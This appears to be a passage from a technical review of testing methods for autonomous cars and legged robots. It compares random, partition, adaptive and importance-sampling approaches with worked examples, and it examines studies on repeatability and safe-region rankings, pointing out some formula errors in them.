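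They usually measure a method by the expected number of tests up to the first failure, known as the *F-measure*. If a share θ of all test cases fails and the tester draws cases with equal probability, allowing repeats, the F-measure is 1/θ. (θ equals the failure rate p of earlier sections only if all test cases are equally common in operation.) Another measure is the chance Pₙ of at least one failure in n tests, which for random testing is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. The two are linked by

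F = (1 − P₀) + (1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + …

so a method that is more likely to have found a failure after any given number of tests also needs fewer tests on average.

### Dividing test cases into classes

*Partition testing* divides the test cases into classes, such as hard and gentle braking, and runs a set number from each. If the cases in each class either all failed or all passed, one test per class would be enough, but real classes are usually mixed.

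Researchers have long disputed the value of partition testing. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the debate to two books from the 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design tests, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing in simulations and found partition testing only marginally better. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) repeated the comparison under other conditions and got similar results.

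Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used a mathematical model to work out when the division helps. If the tester runs nᵢ tests from class i, in which a share θᵢ of cases fails, the chance of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

Suppose ten of 1,000 test cases for the braking car fail. The lead car brakes hard in 100 of the cases and gently in 900, and the tester has time for 20 runs.

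| Where the ten failures are | 20 random runs | 10 hard, 10 gentle | 2 hard, 18 gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in hard braking | 18.2% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| One in hard braking, nine in gentle | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| All in gentle braking | 18.2% | 10.6% | 18.2% |

Drawing ten runs from each class tests hard braking nine times as intensively as gentle braking. Compared with random testing, this more than triples the chance of finding a failure if the failures are all in hard braking, but reduces it by about 40% if they are all in gentle braking.

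The last column divides the runs in proportion to the size of each class, and it never falls below random testing. Chen, Tse and Yu report a proof that this is the only division of the runs that can't do worse than random testing wherever the failures are. One half of the result follows from a familiar inequality between averages. With proportional runs, nᵢ/n is the share of test cases in class i, and

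(1 − θ₁)^(n₁/n) × (1 − θ₂)^(n₂/n) × … ≤ (n₁/n)(1 − θ₁) + (n₂/n)(1 − θ₂) + … = 1 − θ

The left side is a geometric average of the pass rates and the right side is their arithmetic average, which is never smaller. Raising both sides to the power n shows that the chance of missing every failure is no higher than with random testing.

Despite this protection, proportional runs find a failure only 19.0% of the time if all failures are in hard braking, compared with 65.1% for an equal split. A tester can improve proportional testing somewhat by using as many equal-sized classes as there are tests and running one test from each. On programs with deliberately inserted errors, this method beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most. Much larger gains require knowing which classes contain the failures.

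### Spreading tests apart

Choosing one test from each equal-sized class keeps the tests from bunching together. Adaptive random testing spreads them out more directly, assuming that failures cluster. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of control software for nuclear reactors in which virtually every fault caused failures in one connected region of inputs. If failures cluster, passes do too, so the next test should be far from those that have already passed.

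In the original version, the tester draws a few random candidates and runs the one whose nearest earlier test is farthest away. Suppose the lead car can brake at anything up to 8 m/s², and the car under test has passed at 2 and 6 m/s². If the candidates are 1.5, 3.7 and 6.4 m/s², their distances to the nearest earlier test are 0.5, 1.7 and 0.4, so the tester runs 3.7. The method uses only the positions of earlier tests and ignores how close the car came to a collision in them.

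In an experiment on 12 numerical programs with inserted errors, the method needed 30% to 50% fewer tests than random testing in most cases. Other methods, which drew exclusion zones around earlier tests or divided the inputs into regions, had similar results, and the largest improvement was always around 50%.

### Why the saving stops at half

Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, examined whether a better way of spreading tests could save more tests. They assumed that the tester knows the exact size, shape and orientation of the failure region but nothing about its location, so every possible location is equally likely. Even with this unrealistic amount of knowledge, no method can reduce the expected number of tests to less than half that of random testing with repeats allowed. The result also holds when there are several failure regions.

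A simplified calculation shows where the half comes from. If all locations are equally likely, any given test has a probability θ of hitting the failure region (ignoring effects at the edges of the input range). Until the first failure, every result is simply "pass", so the tester could have written down the whole sequence of tests in advance. The chance that at least one of the first n tests fails is therefore at most nθ. For θ = 1%,

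F ≥ 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + … + 0.01 = 50.5

compared with 100 for random testing. A regular grid reaches this limit. If the car fails in a band 0.08 m/s² wide somewhere between 0 and 8 m/s², tests spaced 0.08 m/s² apart can't miss it. Exactly one of the 100 tests fails, and it is equally likely to be any of them, so the average is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5.

The grid's advantage over random testing comes mostly late in the search. After ten tests, random testing has a 9.6% chance of having found a failure, and the grid has a 10% chance. After 100 tests, the chances are 63% for random testing and 100% for the grid. The grid avoids the long searches that occur when random testing keeps returning to regions it has already tested.

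The saving also depends on whether the random baseline can repeat cases. If only one of 10,000 cases fails, random testing takes 10,000 runs on average with repeats and 5,000.5 without them, so banning repeats accounts for the whole saving. If 100 neighbouring cases fail, banning repeats lowers the average from 100 to 99, and spreading out the tests lowers it to 50.5. The saving from spreading doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the theorem's average includes shuffled systems in which the failures are not neighbours.

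The limit no longer applies if the tester can also see how near the car came to a collision in a passing run. The tester can use that to choose the next test, whose chance of hitting a failure can then be far higher than θ. In the hand search, three of 76 cases ended in a collision, so random testing with repeats would take 25.3 runs on average to find one. Half of that is 12.7, but the tester found a collision in four runs by following the smallest gap. The limit also doesn't apply if the tester already knows something about where the failures are, such as that harder braking is more dangerous for this car. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that adaptive random testing needs information about where the failures are to reduce the number of tests any further.

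### When choosing a test takes longer than running it

A method that needs half as many tests as random testing doesn't necessarily take half the time, because choosing the tests also takes time. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, tried the method of that name on 3,727 programs with automatically inserted faults, using nearly ten trillion test cases. They found it "highly inefficient even on trivial problems" once they counted the time spent calculating distances. On a standard example program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. They also criticise earlier studies for using simulations or programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

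The problem is easy to miss when failure rates are high and searches end after few tests, because the number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. With ten candidates per test, choosing test n takes 10(n − 1) distance calculations. A search that ends after 50 tests needs about 12,000 in total, while one that ends after 50,000 needs 12.5 billion, which takes about two minutes on a computer that calculates 100 million distances per second.

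Whether two minutes matter depends on how long each test takes to run. Suppose adaptive random testing saves 50,000 of the 100,000 tests that random testing would need. If each test takes a millionth of a second, random testing runs all 100,000 in a tenth of a second, so adaptive random testing is more than 1,000 times slower. If each test is a ten-second car simulation, skipping 50,000 of them saves almost six days. The timing criticism is therefore much weaker for simulated vehicles than for small programs. In *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, Merkel (2005) had also proposed faster ways to spread tests, such as number sequences that cover the range evenly.

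Arcuri and Briand have another objection that doesn't depend on time. With a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which ten tests on a grid had a 10% chance of finding one and ten random tests had a 9.6% chance.

In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) replies for a group that had developed ARTOO, a version of adaptive random testing for object-oriented programs. ARTOO needed fewer tests than random testing but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault. Meyer agrees that the number of tests is not a particularly useful measure and prefers the number of faults found over time. But he rejects conclusions based on inserted faults, because swapping a plus for a minus doesn't resemble the logical errors that programmers make. The same objection applies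 to the 12 programs on which adaptive random testing did well.

If a method needs a share r of the tests that random testing needs, and each test takes c times as long, it saves time only if

r × c < 1

For example, a method that needs one fifth of the tests but takes six times as long per test takes 20% longer overall. The table assumes random testing needs 1,000 runs, while the other method needs 200 but spends 50 seconds choosing each one.

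| Length of a run | Random testing | Cleverer method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6.9 days | 1.5 days |

A method that only spreads tests apart needs at least half as many tests as random testing to find a failure, so it is slower overall if choosing each test takes longer than running it.

Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, extend the analysis to testers who want to cover most of the inputs or find many errors, and leave out the search for a single failure. They compare random testing with an ideal method that divides the inputs into classes in which either every input fails or none does, and never tests a class twice. Suppose there are k classes of equal size, a random test takes one unit of time, and an ideal test takes c units. The ideal method covers a share x of the inputs in ckx units. After n random tests, a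 share of about e^(−n/k) is still uncovered, so random testing takes k ln(1/(1 − x)) units. The two take equally long if

c = ln(1/(1 − x))/x

To cover 80% of the inputs, c is about 2, so even the ideal method is slower than random testing if each of its tests takes more than twice as long. For 99%, c is 4.65. The ideal method can afford more time per test if the classes differ in size, but Böhme and Paul derive a limit that holds for any mix of sizes:

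c ≤ 1/(e × x(1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. This gives 4.1 for 90% coverage and about 19 for 98%. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, for instance, a method that aims for 90% coverage must take less than 41 milliseconds per test.

Random testing finds errors quickly at first because nearly every test reaches a new class, but it slows down later because most tests repeat a class already tested. In another of their examples, 15 of 1,000 equal classes contain an error, and the ideal method takes twice as long per test as random testing. After 800 units of time, random testing has found about eight errors and the ideal method six. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units, and the ideal method leads from then on.

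### Where random testing keeps up

Random testing's performance in ARCH-COMP, with ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, would depend on the share of test cases that fail. The last column gives the upper limit, nθ, for a method that spreads out its tests without knowing where the failures are.

| Share of test cases that fail | Random testing finds a failure | Limit for spreading tests |
|---|---|---|
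| 1% | over 99.9% of attempts | 100% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 14% | 15% |
| 0.001% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Some contest problems belong near the top of this table. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) compares search tools on ARCH-COMP problems from the 2023 round and two lane-keeping problems from SBFT 2023, another tool competition. It excludes every ARCH-COMP problem for which random search found a failure in more than half of 50 attempts of 75 runs each. That success rate implies that at least about 0.9% of cases fail, so random testing would almost certainly find a failure within 1,500 runs. The paper also excludes two problems that at most one tool had solved. These exclusions make it easier to tell search tools apart, but the remaining problems can't be used to estimate how often a tester would have managed without a search tool.

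*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that in the 2024 round, the tools found failures about equally often on nearly all problems, but the average number of simulations varied considerably. A low number could mean that a tool is good or that a problem is easy, and a random baseline helps distinguish the two. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues include a random baseline alongside the best 2025 tools on five of that year's six systems.

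Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the average number of tests needed to find a failure. Chen, Kuo and Merkel show in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that the number of random tests up to the first failure follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is almost as large as its mean when failures are rare. The average of ten attempts then has a standard error of about 32% of the mean, so even a method that halves the number of tests might not be clearly distinguishable from random testing.

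Randomly chosen test values can also improve on an expert's. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues tested an adaptive cruise control in simulation in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*. (SOTIF is a safety standard that requires testing in scenarios.) An expert had divided each continuous quantity, such as speed, into three ranges and chosen a fixed value for each range. The researchers inserted random faults to create 50 faulty versions of the system, then counted how many faulty versions each set of scenarios exposed. They repeated the random draws ten times.

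With 80 scenarios that covered every pair of settings, drawing random values within the expert's ranges exposed significantly more faulty versions than using fixed values. Thirty scenarios with values drawn from the whole range did about as well as the 80 with fixed values. The researchers still covered combinations of discrete settings, such as vehicle types, systematically, so this wasn't pure random testing. They also tried redrawing the values up to 50 times if no object came into the sensor's view within the first ten seconds, and report that this exposed even more faults.

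Search had a clearer advantage in the SafePlanner test of Apollo, where the full method found ten distinct bugs and random testing found four. Both had nine hours, so the comparison includes the time each spent choosing tests. SafePlanner also had information about distances and the software's code, which a method that only spreads tests out does not have.

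## Does efficiency carry over to another system or a repeated trial?

SafePlanner found more distinct bugs than random testing in Apollo, but it might not do so in another driving system. A regulator needs a testing method that works on products from many manufacturers, and Weng and colleagues count even the same robot as a different system once its software is updated. The regulator also needs the results to be roughly the same when two laboratories test the same robot.

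### The same pushes against two controllers

Weng and colleagues tested two controllers for Cassie, a two-legged walking robot, with the same set of pushes. Each controller was weak against pushes from a different direction, so an order of tests that quickly made the robot fall under one controller was slow to do so under the other.

Suppose a tester has 50 pushes from the left and 50 from the right. Each controller falls in response to ten of these pushes, all from its weak side. The tester picks pushes from each side at random, without repeats. The table shows the average number of runs to the first fall.

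| Order of testing | Weak on the left | Weak on the right | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left pushes first | 4.6 | 54.6 | 29.6 |
| All right pushes first | 54.6 | 4.6 | 29.6 |
| Random order | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Alternating, starting on the left | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

Starting with left pushes halves the number of runs on the controller that is weak on the left, but on the other controller it takes six times as many runs as random testing. Results from the first controller alone would therefore mislead a tester. Alternating sides gives up most of the possible gain but does slightly better than random testing on average.

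In Weng and colleagues' experiments, an order of tests that was good for one controller was bad for the other. They present this as support for the impossibility theorem, but it would also happen if most real controllers shared some weaknesses and differed in others.

The strength of a push is also an unreliable guide to whether a robot will fall, as shown by the robot that survived a hard push but fell under a gentler one. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) say that tests of simulated and real legged robots have repeatedly found no simple relation between the strength of a disturbance and the risk of falling.

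### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testers could skip many runs if an autopilot that passed a hard test always passed every easier one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call such an autopilot *rational*. They define one test as easier than another if every way of driving that is safe in the harder test is also safe in the easier one.

In their tests, a car has to cross or join the path of another car that has priority. The other car approaches at the speed limit, and a third car is stopped further along the tested car's route. Suppose the tested car starts from rest 10 m before the crossing point, accelerates at 2 m/s² and can brake at 5 m/s². It reaches the crossing point after 3.2 seconds at 6.3 m/s and needs another 4 m to stop. If the speed limit is 15 m/s, the car can safely go first only if the approaching car starts at least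 47 m away and the stationary car is at least 4 m beyond the crossing point. (This ignores the cars' lengths.) Increasing either distance makes the test easier, so a rational autopilot that passes at 50 m and 5 m will also pass at 60 m and 10 m.

Li and colleagues varied both distances for eight openly available autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL consist of separate modules, while InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end AI systems. Five of the eight had collisions or other safety failures in tests that were easier than ones they had passed:

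| Autopilot | Situation | Share of tests with such a failure (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Merging | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | Crossing with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Merging | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Merging | 4.9% |

The other three autopilots aren't necessarily rational. Autoware never moved in any of the lane-change tests, and LGSVL failed from every starting state at traffic lights. An autopilot that fails at every distance can't pass a hard test and then fail an easier one, so the absence of that pattern doesn't show that it is rational.

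Hard tests still found most of the failures. In Apollo's lane changes, 29.4% of tests ended in a failure near the point where going first only just becomes possible, while 3.9% failed even though a harder test had passed. A tester looking for any failure should therefore start near that point. But a tester who runs only the hardest tests and assumes the rest would pass will miss the second kind of failure, which random draws from the same tests would find after about 26 runs on average.

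Even changes that should make no difference can affect a test's result. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which autopilots passed a test but failed it after the tester rotated the whole scene on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged. In one of their own tests, LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point. When they added another car 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

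### Passing from the start and failing from halfway

A tester might also assume that if a run is safe, the car would be safe starting from any state in that run. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*. They tested it by comparing how an autopilot braked or accelerated over a whole manoeuvre with how it behaved when started partway through.

A car that always brakes at the same rate b passes this test. Its speed v after a distance x satisfies

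v² = v₀² − 2bx

where v₀ is the starting speed. The speed falls along the same curve wherever on the curve the car starts. Only LGSVL braked consistently in this sense, and none of the eight autopilots accelerated consistently.

Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m. A car at 27.5 m/s covers these distances in 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, so a delay of that length before braking could explain the differences.

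In a test at a crossing, the Carla autopilot started at 5.0 m/s, reached 6.3 m/s after 2.7 m, and passed. When Li and colleagues started a new run from that position and speed, with the other cars where they had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated less and collided with an approaching car.

The follower in the braking example isn't determinate either, because restarting its run partway through resets its reaction delay. A simulator that saves the autopilot's internal memory along with the positions and speeds would avoid this, but a track test usually can't save that memory.

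Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate, so that a few hard tests can stand in for many others. They find it hard to imagine how developers could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end AI system. Without that guarantee, testers would have to check that each autopilot is rational before relying on the smaller set of tests.

### Reusing dangerous scenarios

Rerunning test cases that ended in collisions is a good way to check whether a developer has fixed the original fault, but the tester learns little from a pass about faults that the earlier car didn't have. For example, another car could pass the high-speed test case from the search by hand and still overlook slow traffic.

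Libraries built with a surrogate model, which stands in for the system under test, have the same weakness. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, say that such libraries often work poorly on systems that differ from the model. They define the gap for a starting state s as

gap(s) = f*(s) − f(s)

where f*(s) is the actual probability that the system fails from s, and f(s) is the predicted probability.

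Their method, IRTest, uses test results to reduce this gap. It starts with a neural network trained on runs of the surrogate, with equal numbers of passes and failures in each training batch because failures are so rare. The tester then draws starting states from

q(s) = ε p(s) + (1 − ε) p(s) 1{f(s) > h}/P(f(s) > h)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s in normal operation, and a state counts as dangerous if its predicted failure probability is above h. With probability ε, the tester draws an ordinary state. Otherwise, the tester keeps drawing states until the network predicts that one is dangerous, and runs the test from that state. After a set number of runs, the tester retrains the network on the results.

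The share ε limits how much a bad prediction can slow the search for a failure. Suppose the car fails once in 100,000 ordinary runs, ε is 0.1 and the network marks one state in 1,000 as dangerous. If all failures start from the marked states, the tester finds one after about 111 runs on average. If none do, only the ordinary draws can produce a failure, and the average rises to a million runs, ten times as many as with random testing.

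Retraining can improve on this second figure, but only by a limited amount. When tests from the marked states pass, the network learns that those states are safer than it predicted, but not where the failures are, and it may go a long time without a failure to learn from.

When runs are scarce, Yang and colleagues use importance sampling to reweight a mixture of simpler models, which avoids retraining the whole network. They report that IRTest found failures more efficiently across different kinds of systems.

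### A hundred trials and a hundred estimates

Efficiency can also vary between repeated tests of one system. Capito and colleagues reran Feng and colleagues' published code for a driving environment that makes surrounding traffic more dangerous at critical moments. In 100 trials with the same simulated car, they got 100 different estimates of its crash risk, and the number of runs per trial varied widely. When they replaced the car's driving software with two versions that generally drove worse, the longest trial fell from nearly 90,000 runs to about 4,000.

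Much of this is to be expected. An estimate with many decimal places will almost never repeat exactly, even if all the estimates are close to the truth. The trials also stopped when the *relative half-width* (half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate) was small enough, and a car that crashes more often reaches a given relative precision in fewer runs. Nobody knows the crash rate in advance, so a regulator can't predict how long a test will take or what it will cost.

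Differences between trials can also change which system looks safer. Capito and colleagues pushed Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot, while it walked under each of two controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other based on a mathematical model of walking. They estimated the risk of falling 35 times for each controller and compared every estimate for one with every estimate for the other. The learned controller had the lower estimate in 35 of the 1,225 pairs and the higher one in the rest. Each trial appears in 35 pairs, so a single unusual trial could account for all 35 pairs in which the learned controller looked safer.

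### Rounding results so that laboratories agree

Capito and colleagues call a method *repeatable* if two independent tests of the same system give exactly the same result with a probability of at least 1 − β. They achieve this by rounding, a technique they adapt from research on reproducible machine learning:

1. The regulator chooses a spacing α and draws a random offset between 0 and α.
2. The first boundary lies at the offset, and the others follow at intervals of α. The regulator gives the same boundaries to every laboratory.
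3. Each laboratory estimates the failure rate as usual.
4. It reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its estimate.

Suppose the spacing α is 0.02 and the offset is 0.013, so one interval runs from 0.013 to 0.033. Two laboratories with estimates of 0.024 and 0.027 both report its midpoint, 0.023. If the offset had been 0.005, a boundary at 0.025 would have separated the estimates, and the laboratories would have reported 0.015 and 0.035. Since the offset is random, the chance that a boundary separates the estimates is the distance between them divided by the spacing, or 0.003/0.02 = 15%.

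If the boundaries were fixed and a system's failure rate lay on one of them, the laboratories would disagree about half the time, however many runs they did. Shifting the boundaries by a random offset makes this unlikely for any particular system. The regulator could still draw an offset that puts a boundary on the system's failure rate, so the probability 1 − β accounts for the chance of such a draw.

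Repeatability is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, give the example of a method that always reports the same number, whatever the robot does. Wide intervals cause a milder version of this problem, because two robots with different failure rates can get the same result.

### What exact agreement costs

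Suppose a regulator wants the reported failure rate to be within τ of the truth, except with probability ε, and two laboratories to agree with a probability of at least 1 − β. Capito and colleagues give the sufficient number of runs per laboratory as

n = 4 ln(2/ε) / (2τ²(β − 2ε)²)

For τ = 0.01, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 16.6 million runs. Accuracy alone would require

n = ln(2/ε) / (2τ²)

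by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded results can stray from its true value. That gives about 26,500 runs, so agreement multiplies the cost by 4/(β − 2ε)² = 625.

So many runs are needed because rounding can move an estimate by half the spacing. The spacing must be less than 0.02 to keep the error within 0.01, and two estimates must be much closer together than that for a rounding boundary to fall between them only rarely. In effect, the formula requires each estimate to be accurate to 0.0004 instead of 0.01, and 25 times the precision takes 625 times as many runs.

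This is more than necessary, because with a spacing of 0.0185, each estimate only needs to be within 0.00074 of the truth. Two estimates then differ by at most 0.0015, so a boundary separates them at most 8% of the time. There is also a 2% chance that at least one estimate is less accurate, which brings the total to the permitted 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, meeting these conditions takes about 4.8 million runs, or 182 times the number needed for accuracy alone.

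Both figures are for an error of one percentage point, which is too large to be useful for a car that fails once in 100,000 runs. For an error of 0.000001, a tenth of that car's failure rate, the formula would require 1.7 quadrillion runs. Importance sampling doesn't reduce this number, because the formula doesn't depend on how the tester draws the runs.

Capito and colleagues therefore propose another rule for importance sampling:

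n = e^(D + c)

D is the average logarithm of the weight in normal operation, and it measures how far the proposal distribution is from the reference distribution. The tester increases c until a bound on the average error is small enough. The bound depends on how often large weights occur and on the highest failure rate that any system in the testing programme might have. The tester can calculate n before the first run, and it is the same for every system, so the regulator knows in advance how much testing each system will need.

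They tried this rule on a simulated pendulum with three controllers. For each controller, all 100 trials of 145,800 runs gave the same rounded result. But the settings allowed an error of 0.1 and guaranteed agreement only 60% of the time. Two ordinary random tests of that size would also have agreed about 99% of the time, because the rounding intervals were 0.14 wide and the standard error would be about 0.001. The new rule saved no runs in this case, since the general formula requires only about 7,300 for the same error and agreement, with ε = 0.01.

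### Stopping when the results vary little

The 2025 paper keeps the rounding but lets each laboratory stop once its results are precise enough. Dietrich and colleagues add a margin to their estimate to get an upper limit on the failure rate, and testing can stop when that margin is at most γ, the permitted error before rounding. When the weighted results vary little, this takes far fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality requires, because the inequality assumes the worst possible variance. The rule also lets laboratories sample differently or change their proposal during the test.

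Weng and colleagues tried it on the driving environment and report that 95 of 100 pairs of trials agreed. They also report that their longest trial took about 600 times fewer runs than the longest original trial and about 80 times fewer than the average original trial. The first comparison suggests that their longest trial took around 150 runs.

The correct formula for the margin doesn't support a guarantee after so few runs. It has a term proportional to W, the largest possible weighted result, but Weng and colleagues print W² instead. With their settings (γ = 3 × 10⁻⁹, W = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01), the printed version allows a test to stop after about 42 runs, but the correct one requires at least 412,000, more than four times the length of the longest original trial. Even if W were the largest value they observed, 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, the minimum would be about 1,400 runs.

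The 90% agreement that Weng and colleagues promise doesn't follow either. Their intervals are 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ wide, but two estimates that are each within 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the truth can differ by 6 × 10⁻⁹, and they would then always fall in different intervals. Weng and colleagues calculate the chance of agreement with an integral but evaluate it incorrectly. The correct value gives a 53% chance, and only if the estimates are spread evenly over the permitted range.

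The trials agreed more often than that because the estimates were much closer together than the permitted error. This closeness is hard to explain. The original trials stopped at an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. With an eightieth of the runs and the same sampling, the error should be about nine times as large, and rounding can't remove that error. The reported saving therefore needs an independent check.

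The experiments with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, are less extreme. In a test of how precisely its hand returned to the same position, 196 of 200 trials gave the same result, each after about 600 movements. For walking, Weng and colleagues scored how far the robot strayed from its commanded speed and direction, from 0 for no error to 1. They ran 40 simulated trials, ten with each of four ways of choosing commands, and all gave a score of 0.47. Two trials with the physical robot, a week apart and with different sampling methods, both gave 0.39, one after 240 runs and the other after 222.

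Rounding could account for much of the difference between 0.47 and 0.39, which Weng and colleagues interpret as a clear gap between simulation and reality. The rounding intervals were about 0.076 wide, so the two scores are neighbouring results, and each could be wrong by up to 0.078. A laboratory that publishes a rounded result for comparison with others should also publish the original estimate.

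### Measuring speed-ups on new systems

The benefit of importance sampling also depended on the task in these experiments. For the walking robot, random testing took up to 650 runs, while the most efficient form of importance sampling took 442. For the hand, Weng and colleagues say that no choice of proposal could have sped up the test significantly, because the errors were spread almost evenly over the target positions.

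To find out whether a method's efficiency carries over, researchers would have to measure it on many systems that weren't used to design it. They would fix the method and its settings first, then count the runs that it and random testing need on each new system, including any runs used for adaptation. They would also have to repeat each test, since a single trial may be unusually short or long. None of the studies above does all of this. Li and colleagues, for example, tested eight autopilots, but they looked for inconsistent behaviour and didn't compare the speed of testing methods.

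The results for each system matter as much as the average. Suppose random testing needs 1,000 runs on each of ten cars, and a new method needs 100 runs on nine of them and 10,000 on the last. The new method is ten times as efficient on nine of the cars, but it uses more runs in total (10,900 compared with 10,000).

The zero-failure bound used earlier for almost-safe sets can be used to estimate roughly how many systems such a study would need. If a method beat random testing on all of 29 systems drawn at random from some population, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that it would beat random testing on at least 90% of that population. If it did so on all of only ten systems, the figure would drop to about 74% at the same confidence. Neither result would apply to a new kind of system, such as an end-to-end AI autopilot if all the tested systems were modular.

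## Do safe regions rank testing methods in practice?

When testers cover different cases, Weng and colleagues rank them by their almost-safe sets instead of by run counts. This ranking is useful only if the testers' safe regions nest inside one another in practice and if testers can find that out in a reasonable number of runs. Weng and colleagues tried the ranking in two simulations, one of a walking robot and one of a car following another car.

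### Two sets of pushes on a walking robot

In the robot experiment, Cassie had to settle at a walking speed of 0.4 m/s without falling while the tester pushed its torso for one second out of every two. Each run lasted up to ten seconds. At the start, the robot was moving at between −0.2 m/s (walking backwards) and 0.8 m/s, and was speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. One of its two controllers, picked at random before each run, controlled its walking.

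The two testers drew their pushes from different sets of forces, set 1 and set 2. The sets covered different parts of the range and neither was simply stronger, so comparing forces couldn't show which tester was more aggressive. Weng and colleagues mapped the region that was safe against set 1, then started runs inside it with pushes from set 2. The result supported the claim that set 1 is at least as aggressive as set 2. The table compares the number of runs this check took with the number needed to directly map the region that was safe against set 2.

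| Tolerance ε | Check set 2 from inside the first region | Map the second region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88 runs | 271 runs |
| 0.01 | 917 runs | 3,061 runs |
| 0.001 | 9,206 runs | 18,482 runs |

The run counts for the check exactly match the numbers of failure-free runs that the zero-failure bound requires for β = 0.0001, so Cassie never fell during the check. Mapping a region ends with the same number of failure-free runs, so the check saves only the search that comes before them.

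The table leaves out the runs for mapping the first region, which both approaches need. If mapping the first region took as many runs as mapping the second, the check would reduce the total number of runs by only 25% to 35%.

Failure rates gave the same ranking here. In 1,000 runs per set, with starting states drawn from the whole range, Cassie fell in 17% of runs with set 1 and 10% with set 2. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so these runs were enough to show which set caused more falls. But only the check from inside the region showed that Cassie rarely falls against set 2 when it starts from states that were safe against set 1.

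### Five lead cars and two controllers

In the driving experiment, the tested car followed one other car on a straight three-lane road. The state had four variables: the gap between the cars (0 to 50 m), their sideways offset (up to one lane, or 3.7 m, in either direction) and each car's speed (0 to 25 m/s). Only rear-end collisions counted as failures.

Weng and colleagues tested a cruise controller and a lane-changing controller. The cruise controller stays in its lane and can avoid a collision only by braking. It uses the Intelligent Driving Model, a common formula for how a driver adjusts speed to the car ahead. The lane-changing controller adds MOBIL, a rule that chooses lane changes to keep overall braking low.

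They combined each controller with five testing policies for the lead car and measured the failure rate in 1,000 runs per combination.

| Policy | What the lead car does | Failures, lane-changing controller | Failures, cruise controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Keeps its lane and speed | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Braking | Keeps its lane and brakes to a stop | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Hybrid | Cuts in from the next lane, then brakes to a stop | 16.4% | 17.8% |
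| Predictive | Predicts the tested car's path and moves towards it | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Learned | Follows a neural network trained to cause collisions | 40.7% | 41.0% |

Even the steady policy causes some collisions, presumably because some starting states put a fast car close behind a slow one.

The braking and hybrid policies resemble manoeuvres in official tests of driver assistance systems. If the lead car starts in the tested car's lane, the hybrid policy simply brakes. Otherwise it drives in the next lane and adjusts its speed until the time to collision,

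gap / (tested car's speed − lead car's speed),

is between 0 and 2 seconds. Then it cuts in and brakes. (The paper prints the sideways offset in place of the gap, apparently by mistake.)

The predictive policy can change lanes repeatedly to stay in front of the tested car. The learned policy chooses a speed and a lane ten times a second, and its training rewarded rear-end collisions and short distances between the cars. None of the three policies cuts in when the gap is 2 m or less.

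### Which policies could be ranked

Weng and colleagues mapped the safe region for all ten combinations with ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001. For the lane-changing controller, seven of the ten pairs of policies could be ranked. Braking was more aggressive than steady driving, and the hybrid, predictive and learned policies were each more aggressive than both. (Some of the subset signs in the paper's text point the wrong way, but its table of results supports this order.)

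The order was almost the same for the cruise controller, except that 0.2% of the state space was safe against the learned policy but not against the braking policy. This is well within the 1% tolerance, so it gives little reason to call the two policies incomparable.

The three harshest policies could not be ranked against each other with either controller. For each pair, the table shows how much of the state space was safe against only one of the two policies when the tested car could change lanes.

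| Pair of policies (Weng and colleagues) | Safe only against the first | Safe only against the second |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid and predictive | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Hybrid and learned | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| Predictive and learned | 24.5% | 5.8% |

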